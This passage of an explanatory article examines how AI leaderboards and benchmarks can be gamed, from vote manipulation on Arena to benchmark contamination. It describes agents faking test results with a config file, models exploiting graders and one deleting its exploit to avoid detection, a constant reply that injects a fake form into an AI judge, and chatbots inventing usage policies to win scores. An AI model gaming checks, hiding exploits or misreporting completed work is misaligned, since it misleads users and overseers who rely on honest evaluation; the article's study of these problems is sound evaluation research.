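Here $\eta$ is model A's advantage over model B, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The advantage combines the difference in the models' general strengths with an adjustment for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then weight these adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

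Weighting can change which model ranks higher. Suppose people under 35 prefer A to B 60% of the time and older people only 45% of the time. On a site where 70% of voters are under 35, A wins 55.5% of the votes. If under-35s make up 30% of the population, A would win only 49.5% of a representative vote, so B should rank higher. But weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics, and HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender, education or income.

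Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, many models were too close to separate. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

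Some of this movement is noise, because each group made only roughly 2,000 comparisons and a typical model appeared in about 150 of them. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect of age, since rankings moved only half as much among ethnic and political groups of about the same size. Arena has little information about its visitors, so it can't tell whether a model leads because people in general prefer it or because young people prefer it and cast more of the votes.

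### What the panel couldn't judge

Participants chose an overall winner in 90% of comparisons, but when Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties. The models may have been equally safe. The researchers also suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out such differences, which seems likely. Their AI classifier labelled 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information, and people who ask for information often can't judge the answer.

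Recruiting the voters doesn't stop a provider from winning with a confident tone. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback gave too little weight to factual errors and favored assertive answers. They also released their full data set, so providers can train models on the panel's preferences much as they do on Arena's.

The panel is expensive, too. At £9 an hour, each 15-minute comparison costs £2.25 in pay. The study's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, required about 24,000 comparisons. Pay for those comes to about £54,000, before recruitment fees and the cost of running the models. Matching the nine million votes on Arena's text ranking would cost over £20 million in pay alone. Every new model also needs new paid comparisons, which helps to explain why Prolific's *Leaderboards* page lists 27 models for HUMAINE while Arena's text ranking has 427.

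Scale AI's rival ranking, SEAL Showdown, also draws its voters from a known pool, the people who do paid work on Scale's platform. This makes it harder to create thousands of fake voters. But these voters also prefer long, well-formatted answers, so a provider can expect to gain votes there too by adjusting how its model formats answers.

### Expert questions and professional work

Arena Expert selects difficult prompts but not voters, so it doesn't keep out false votes or people who can't judge the answers. Its small number of votes also makes clones more effective, as the simulations by Hays and colleagues showed. But it costs Arena almost nothing, because visitors were already sending these prompts.

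In July 2026 Arena also began publishing a ranking based on both factual accuracy and preference. This helps address the problem of voters missing factual errors, which no choice of prompts can fix because errors are harder to spot in answers to harder questions.

The Remote Labor Index has people judge finished work instead of conversation. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that professionals were once paid to do. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

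A score of 41.3% is meaningful even if no other model is tested, whereas an Arena score measures only how a model compares with others. Clones and strategic votes don't help here because models aren't scored against each other, and a charming answer helps little if the client wanted a working 3D animation. The gap between first and second place is also much clearer than on Arena's text ranking.

But the projects are fixed, so they could leak into training data, and a developer can practice on similar commissions. Providers can also try several settings and publish the best result. Anthropic's figure is for high effort, and a customer who pays for less effort may get worse work. The index is slow to expand because each new project needs a professional's finished work for comparison, and people must inspect everything each new agent delivers.

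### What Agent Mode records

Agent Mode, which Arena launched on June 4, 2026, lets visitors give a whole job to an AI agent, a model that can run commands, edit files and search the web. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and planning. Visitors downloaded the results more than 50,000 times that week, which suggests that many of them wanted the work.

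Arena randomly assigns a model to each session. The first ranking combined five signals, three from the user and two from the computer's log.

| Signal | What Arena counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last "approve" or "disapprove" on a task | Clicks |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints | Messages |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | Messages |
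| Command recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails | Log |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Log |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a session goes with a given model than with a model drawn at random. If $Y(m)$ is the result a session would have with model $m$, and there are $M$ models, the effect is

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y(m)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[Y(m')].$$

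If users approve 70% of tasks done by one model and the average across models is 60%, that model's effect is 10 percentage points. Arena then averages the effects across the signals. It gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking keeps up as new models arrive and users' tasks change.

This design removes the weakness that Fleisig and colleagues found in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a weak third model would lower the average, but it would raise every other model's effect by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. An attacker who wants A to overtake B would have to use sessions that A or B ran. The coding ranking had 69 entries in November, so if each model were equally likely to run a session, about one session in 35 would be useful to the attacker. Because recent sessions count for more, a burst of false approvals would move the ranking more at first, but its effect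 would fade sooner.

### Where random assignment stops helping

Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks, but only at the start of a session. Steerability is measured only when a user corrects the agent, and how often that happens depends on the model. Suppose model A needs correcting in 10 of 100 tasks, all of them hard, and fixes 6. Model B needs correcting in 40, mostly for careless slips, and fixes 32. B scores 80% and A scores 60%, although B leaves 8 tasks wrong and A leaves 4. Command recovery has the same problem, because a careful agent may fail only on difficult commands.

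Many people will leave without clicking the approval buttons, and the kinds of people who stay may differ from one model to another. For instance, an agent that fails slowly could lose its most frustrated users before they record a disapproval.

Arena revised the signals on November 18, 2026. Four days later, its *Coding Index* (2026), one of the resulting rankings, covered 1,064,228 sessions and used four signals: task completion, praise, steerability and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, with a score of 1,487, but came second on task completion alone, with 1,338, behind Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable must have averaged about 1,537 on the other three. Its large lead therefore came from those three signals, and a buyer who cares only about finished work might choose a different model.

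The median coding task with Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with $0.24 for a task on the text ranking. Users also give up privacy, because the method works only if Arena can see what the agent did with their projects. In October, Arena began letting visitors connect Agent Mode to their email, calendars and online files, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

### The Alignment Index

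Users can approve a task without knowing that the agent deleted a file or skipped a test. Arena had already noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". On October 8, 2026, it introduced the Alignment Index, which first compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in Agent Mode. Arena says the index measures which agent best follows the user's intent and "reports honestly".

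The index covers unauthorized actions, such as deleting files without permission, attribution to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", such as reporting checks that the agent never ran. A log can be much better evidence of these than a vote. If the agent says that all tests passed but the log contains no command that runs them, the claim is false, even if the user believed it.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena found that newer generations did better. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Opus 5.5 sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. These ranks may not be very precise, because with about 3,300 sessions per model, a 2% failure rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. It would be hard to distinguish a model with that rate from one that failed 2.5% of the time.

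A person or an AI model also has to decide which sessions count as failures. Reading all 90,000 at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours, so a model presumably does most of the labeling. In a separate study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an AI judge reads each transcript with written rules for one kind of misbehavior. It records whether the behavior occurred, whether that judgment was a close call, and whether the case was severe, for example because the agent had done damage that was hard to reverse. The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms.

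AI judges can agree with people overall and still disagree about failures. Prolific, which uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge for its alignment ranking, compared the model's verdicts with those of 50 people. The correlation between their scores was 0.84, but on the criteria that mark a response as a failure, agreement was only 0.33 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of failures marked by the judge that people confirm with the share of failures marked by people that the judge also marks, so 0.33 could mean that both are about a third. Prolific attributes the low figure to how rarely those criteria apply. Serious failures in agents' work are presumably rare too, so the same difficulty could affect Arena's index.

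The AI judge's maker may also have models in the ranking. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Checking a log against a rule depends less on taste than choosing the nicer answer does, but the judge still has to decide what counts as "unauthorized". For example, people will disagree about whether an agent asked to tidy a folder may delete duplicates.

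### Dangerous requests, replayed offline

Arena moved further from live judgment with an agent safety ranking on December 3, 2026. According to a report on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models without internet access, and other AI models scored whether the agent had helped.

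The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Counting a request as successful if any of the five attempts worked raised the average to 28.8%, and MiniMax's figure to 68.3%. If each MiniMax attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of success, about 95% of requests would have worked at least once, so it must have refused some requests consistently and carried out others repeatedly.

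The record also showed that in 29.5% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技, the agent took some action before eventually refusing, which a reader of the final answer would miss. No user was present in any of these runs, though. People wrote the original requests and Arena decided which of them an agent should refuse, but the ranking is a fixed test with automated judges.

### Scoring well without behaving better

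These signals differ in how much human judgment they involve. Clicking "approve" is a judgment by the person who wanted the work, while counting failed commands involves no judgment about quality. In the Alignment Index, people supply the task and the limits, and whoever labels the session decides whether the agent stayed within those limits.

A provider could exploit each of these measures differently. To collect praise, it could train an agent to present its work cheerfully and invite a reaction before the user has tested anything. Under the June definition of command recovery, the count stopped at the next command that ran without an error, so an agent could have stopped it with a command that did nothing useful. An agent could also mostly avoid unauthorized actions by asking permission for every step, avoid citing the wrong source by citing nothing, and avoid deceptive completion by adding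 "I may have missed something" to every report. Each of these tactics would improve one measure but make the agent more irritating or less useful.

Combining the signals makes such tricks less effective. An agent that constantly asks for permission should lose praise, and one that falsely claims success to win approval risks a worse alignment score. But this works only if readers look at both rankings. The coding index doesn't include the alignment signals, so a provider with a poor alignment result can advertise only its coding rank.

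Arena also has a new interest in the results, because it now ranks a product of its own. In October 2026 Arena added Max, which chooses a model for each request, to its agent ranking and advertised Max as matching the leaders at 37% lower cost.

Agents might also learn to recognize Arena's environment, as Arena warns that models do with fixed tests. The tasks in Agent Mode are real, but Arena supplies the tools and the working environment, and an agent can see both. A provider could train its model to be more careful whenever it sees Arena's set of tools, and the log would then accurately record good behavior that customers elsewhere wouldn't get. Arena could test for this by giving agents the same tasks with renamed tools and a different layout, and checking whether they still behave as well.

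## Are automated benchmarks easier to game than human votes?

Renaming an agent's tools may stop it from recognizing a test, but won't help if the model has already learned the answers. Developers can also publish only their best results, agents can tamper with the program that scores them, and chatbots can write replies that confuse an automated judge. Whether live votes resist manipulation better than automated benchmarks, as Arena claims, depends on how often these problems occur and how much they can raise a score.

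### Remembering the repair

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI can repair software. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to get them to recall the original repair. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the repair or exact details of the report. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number, and it got the line numbers right.

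OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. If the model solved all 31 from memory, memorization added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

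Memory helps this much because many of the tests are faulty. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, for instance by requiring a function name that was not in the task description. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfectly skilled model with no inside knowledge might score only about 84%.

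OpenAI recommended switching to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The automated count and the engineers' count both found flaws that can block a correct repair in about a quarter of all tasks. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of those tasks anyway, either by guessing from the surrounding code what the tests required or by remembering it. OpenAI competes on these tests, but its audits also cast doubt on its own scores.

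Older tests of general knowledge have leaked too. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions with a text-matching method and classed 13.8% as contaminated. They estimate that this raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the category. The 66.7% they report for philosophy probably means six questions out of nine, since the 513 questions covered 57 subjects.

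One remedy is to write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. To check for memorization, the researchers hid part of each question and had three leading 2026 models guess it. The models guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks. But the questions stop being new once someone publishes them, and new questions aren't necessarily good ones.

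Crowd rankings are better protected against memorization than automated benchmarks, because roughly four in five of their prompts are new. Benchmark contamination can also happen by accident when a company collects public code for training, whereas casting thousands of false votes is deliberate.

### One model, five scores

Developers can also get a real but misleadingly high score by testing a model under several settings and reporting the best result. Li and colleagues measured this in 2024 on Arena-Hard, their automated test built from Arena's prompts. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B different standing instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers.

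| Instruction to the model | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Be chattier | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the score by nine points to 53.5, equivalent to a gain of about 63 points on Arena's scale. Style control removed the reward for extra detail and put the unmodified model first. A company that published the 53.5 would be reporting a true result, but for a setting that few of its customers use. Yann LeCun later described a similar practice in the Llama 4 team.

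The best score from several settings benefits from luck, just as the best score from several private variants does on Arena. But outsiders with access to the model can rerun a public test with ordinary settings, which isn't possible with Arena's votes.

### Nine lines that pass every test

An AI agent that can edit files may be able to fake its own benchmark results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works on SWE-bench. The scoring program runs its tests in the same isolated workspace that contains the agent's changes. It restores the official test files first but leaves any new files in place. An agent can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to "passed".

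The researchers built a tool called BenchJack to look for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weak points and write an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The tool reported 219 flaws, including reference answers that an agent could reach from inside the test.

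These results show what an auditor could do after studying the code, not that published scores are fake. But Wang and colleagues also cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had found about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the fix in the project's version history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

Some benchmarks were much easier to fix than others. After one round of repairs, the original exploits stopped working on almost all the benchmarks, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly vulnerable. On the four benchmarks with better basic designs, three rounds of repairs brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%. It fell to zero on WebArena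 and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop computers. That means BenchJack found no more exploits there, though a more capable agent still might.

A benchmark can also keep the agent away from the scoring from the start. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, keeps its hidden data in a separate offline program that accepts only the files the agent is supposed to submit. Reviewers examined all 2,912 runs by 14 models and found eight scores that came from exploits, or fewer than 0.3%. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 percentage points and left the rankings unchanged. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges that the reviewers could have missed some exploits, but they would have had to miss a great many to change these results much.

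### Noticing the test

While solving the "edit_only" task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had correctly concluded that a program it couldn't see would grade its work. OpenAI offers the passage as evidence of contamination but doesn't measure whether noticing the test changed the result.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the evaluation group METR, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs, according to Wang and colleagues. For example, the models inspected the program that had called their code or replaced parts of that program while it ran. Models that looked for the grader had presumably inferred that they were being graded. Anthropic later documented a version of Claude that deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

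Recognizing a test doesn't by itself help a model write a correct repair. It matters more when the test measures conduct, because a model that detects the test can behave well during it. Requests from Arena's visitors look like ordinary use, but a provider may still be able to tell where they come from because they arrive on its servers.

### A reply that answers nothing

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. It got top scores on three well-known tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

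| Test | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Replies that only claimed to be accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful fixed reply exploits the form that the judge reads, which contains the user's request, the two answers with their labels, and a question about which is better. The reply imitates the end of its own answer and the start of a new form. It tells the judge to ignore the earlier answers, then presents a fake request to "output nothing", followed by two empty answers.

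The judge now seems to be comparing two identical blanks, and it tends to choose the first one. The reply labels the blanks so that choosing the first counts as a win for the null model. The researchers designed the reply to work in either position, so swapping the order of the answers didn't stop it from working.

This text alone had a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval after the correction for length. To improve it, the researchers added a string of characters at the beginning, changed the string at random many times and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the reply. They used requests from a different public collection, so keeping the test questions secret would not have stopped them. The length correction, meant to make the test fairer, raised the final win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the fixed reply was short.

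Zheng and colleagues assume that people would never prefer a reply that ignores the question. They are surely close to right, since a visitor who asks for a cake recipe and gets one recipe and one page of broken formatting will vote for the recipe. Anyone who read the null model's answers would also spot the trick immediately, so someone actually trying to cheat would need a less obvious method.

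By 2026, ordinary training had produced such a trick without anyone designing it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small chatbots to earn high scores from different AI judges. Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then graded the chatbots with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the judges' training examples.

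Chatbots trained with the quick judges learned to get high scores from those judges but did worse with the stronger one. Chatbots trained with the reasoning judges did very well with the stronger one, but partly by fooling it. They learned to refuse the request, claim that it broke a usage policy they had made up, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The judge's instructions already included a rule against answers that try to manipulate the score.

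The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the answers of a Llama model with eight billion parameters over those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the small model above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Training took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, which would cost about $15,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the cost of training the judge.

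GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger judge might detect made-up policies. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a study that tested 15 attacks and seven defenses on 12 judge models and found widespread weaknesses. The attacks worked better on judgments of text, such as translations, than on math and logic. Success rates were highest, up to 100%, against small models that a serious benchmark would be unlikely to use.

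Human voters can also be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed experimentally that training a model on human approval can teach it to defend wrong answers convincingly. A human voter and an automated judge may therefore both accept a plausible mistake, but only the judge is likely to accept a refusal when the prompt asked for a story.

### Why developers keep tuning

Even a developer that dislikes these practices has a reason to tune its models for a test if its rivals do. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe this as a game. The benchmark's designer moves first by choosing the rules. The developers then decide, all at once, how much extra training to spend on the test. Developer $i$ receives

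$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i), \qquad \text{score}_i = v(\theta_i,\ \Delta + e_i).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a rank, such as publicity or customers, and $c(e_i)$ is the cost of the developer's extra training $e_i$. A model's score depends on its underlying ability $\theta_i$ and its total preparation for the test. $\Delta$ is the preparation that the designer gives every model before testing, and it is zero on most benchmarks.

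If first place is worth $1 million more than second, and the second-placed company can overtake the leader with $50,000 of extra training, it will spend the money. The leader can respond by training so much that catching up is no longer worthwhile. But once its rivals give up, the leader can save money by training less, which gives them a reason to start again.

Chen and colleagues prove that the contest can settle in only one way, with nobody paying for extra training and the models in order of ability. This can happen only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as it gains:

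$$c\big(e_r^{\text{req}}(\Delta)\big) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for every rank } r \ge 2,$$

where $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the extra training that the model at rank $r$ needs to pass the one above it. If the condition fails at even one rank, there is no stable outcome in which each developer sticks to a fixed amount of training. The abstract makes the stronger claim that current benchmarks have no such outcome. That is plausible for the top places, where scores are close and publicity is valuable, but it depends on rewards and costs that nobody has measured.

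The proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, is to give every model the same training on the type of task before testing it. Training has diminishing returns, so this helps unprepared models catch up but adds little to those whose developers have already prepared them. After that, further training improves any model only slightly, and overtaking a better model becomes very expensive.

The researchers tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using a test about which noun a pronoun refers to. Without the shared preparation, one model needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake the next. After 3,000 shared steps, a model would have needed at least an estimated 384,668 extra steps to do so. The researchers didn't train any model for that long but extended curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps about 128 times further, so the estimate is better evidence that the increase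 is large than of its exact size.

Tune-before-test has practical limits too. A benchmark's designer can't train a company's closed model without the company's help, and the tuned model is no longer the one that customers use. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from changing its own test results. Chen and colleagues leave out random error in the scores, so their result doesn't cover a developer that submits many versions hoping one scores well by chance.

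Crowd rankings encourage the same race, since they also reward rank and their top models have similar scores. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how preference-based rankings shape companies' incentives and the variety of models they produce. On Arena, equal preparation would mean training every model on the same visitors' conversations. Giving every provider the same data would be a weaker rule but much easier to carry out.

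### Five kinds of test compared

Training on a test and rigging a vote are similar problems mathematically. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark made of several data sets as an election in which each data set ranks the models. Training on data set $D$ costs $c_D$ and may change how it ranks them. A developer with budget $\beta$ looks for a group of data sets $S$ with

$$\sum_{D \in S} c_D \le \beta$$

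that would put its model first. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Hardt showing that extra models can also change the order on benchmarks that combine ranks. Cloning is therefore a risk for some automated rankings as well.

In practice, the methods differ in who can cheat, what it costs and whether anyone would notice.

| Method | Who can game it | Cost | How visible | Remedy |
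|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public static tests | Developers, or the agent itself | Almost nothing for a scoring exploit | Exploits appear in logs, but memorized answers are hard to spot | New questions, separate scoring, equal preparation |
| Hidden static tests | Developers who can predict the tasks or record the questions | Training on similar tasks | Low, because outsiders can't see the questions | Regular replacement, outside audits |
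| Automated judges | Developers | A few hours on eight GPUs for a constant reply, about 7,700 GPU-hours for a trained trick | Obvious to anyone who reads the answers | Several judges, people reading a sample |
| Open votes | Providers and any visitor | In one simulation, 696 votes and 45,000 prompts to move second to first | Low for outsiders, higher for the platform | Accounts, votes cast only after release, published checks |
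| Recruited panels | Providers that tune style, or dishonest members | Style tuning, or about 15 minutes per false vote | False votes are traceable, but style tuning looks like ordinary improvement | Fact-checking, members who know the subject |

Arena's claim is right insofar as automated tests are the easiest to fool completely. A program that does no useful work can get nearly full marks from a faulty scoring system or an AI judge that has been tricked, but it would lose almost every human vote.

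A developer trying to move up one place may find a crowd ranking easier to influence than a carefully isolated coding test, especially if its model is already near the top. A more cheerful tone or a few hundred false votes can add seven Arena points, but neither would affect a test that only checks whether a program runs correctly.

Cheating on a public benchmark is also easier for outsiders to prove. They can read the scoring code, repeat the test and look for suspicious files. With votes, they have to rely on Arena to search its own records. This doesn't work if the developer publishes neither the model nor its answers, because outsiders then have only the score to check.

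Hidden tests make memorization harder but give outsiders less to inspect. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, the evaluator has to send the hidden questions there, and the maker can record them. Secrecy also doesn't protect an automated judge, since the null model won without access to the questions.

OpenAI points to GDPval as a better template for future tests. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the whole solution. This addresses both contamination and faulty scoring code, but it relies on human judgment again, and OpenAI calls it "resource-intensive".

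### What 98.6% agreement means

Supporters of automated judges often answer these doubts by pointing out that the judges agree with people. The best-known figure, Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena, comes from a favorable comparison. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts, and corrected both rankings for style. The correlation was 96.7% with neither ranking corrected and 94.9% with only Arena's corrected.

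The result also depends on the judge. The correlation with Arena's general English ranking was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini raised it to 96.5%, which supports using more than one judge.

Other researchers found less agreement. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared nine models and reported correlations with Arena of 85.7% for Arena-Hard, 56.4% for MMLU and 36.8% for GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. With only nine models, one or two changes in rank can shift these figures a lot. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) used 23 models and found that every automated test of chat quality it examined agreed with Arena less than the test's makers had reported.

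Among these comparisons of AI judges with Arena, the lowest agreement comes from *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which tested how much the choice of baseline model matters. It used Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties, that share is

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

The average agreement with Arena was 0.48, meaning the automated and human rankings put about 74% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues' figure for their original 20 models was 0.80, or 90% of pairs. The newer comparison probably includes more models of similar quality, whose order is uncertain in both rankings.

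The same AI judge was much more consistent with itself than with voters. It ranked the models in almost the same order whether it compared each one with a single baseline or compared every pair, with an average tau of 0.90, which means the two rankings agreed on 95% of pairs. A judge can therefore give stable results and still disagree with voters on about a quarter of the pairs, and the correlation can't show which of them is right.

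Agreement between human votes and benchmarks also varies with the kind of test. Huang and colleagues compared the two in *RSI Arena*, an experiment in which AI agents trained ten chatbots. The correlation between the first round of votes and the chatbots' progress on benchmarks was 0.73 overall. It was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard, which both use AI models to judge chat answers, but 0.10 for AIME 2026, a math competition. With only ten chatbots, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from chance.

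Some of this agreement may come from shared tastes. In the same experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes between answers of different lengths, and Li and colleagues' judge also rewarded extra detail. Suppose a model's score from both people and the judge is the sum of its quality $Q$ and its style $S$, and that these vary independently by the same amount. The two rankings would agree perfectly, but the correlation of either score with quality would be only

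$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

High agreement is also easy to achieve when some models are much better than others, because almost any sensible test will rank a leading model above one from two years earlier. It is even weaker evidence that a test is hard to cheat. The null model scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, the test with the reported 98.6% correlation. None of the 20 models used to calculate that correlation gave answers meant to confuse the judge, so it could not predict how the test would score a model that did.

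Arena-Hard and Arena can favor the same kinds of answers, and the same manipulation can also distort both, because Arena-Hard takes its questions from Arena. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone who floods a crowd ranking with prompts that suit one model also contaminates later tests built from those prompts. The automated test would then favor the same model and appear to confirm the crowd ranking.

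### The same pressure on both

None of the studies cited here gives an attacker the same resources against a benchmark and a crowd ranking. The effort required for the null model and the simulated vote attacks can't be compared directly, because the null model was a useless program that reached the top of a table, while the vote attacks moved good models up by a place or two.

Huang, Shen and colleagues tried deleting a few results from both kinds of ranking, but an attacker usually can't delete votes or verdicts.

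*RSI Arena* comes closer in another way, because Huang and colleagues measured the same ten chatbots with both votes and benchmarks. But its agents were trying to build better chatbots, so the results don't show which kind of score is easier to fake.

A direct test would give two teams copies of the same model and equal time, computing power and money. One team would try to raise the model's benchmark scores by any means, and the other would try to win blind votes from the public. Specialists would then check both models' work on new tasks without knowing which team had trained which. The better measure would be the one with the smaller score increase per dollar that was not matched by better work.
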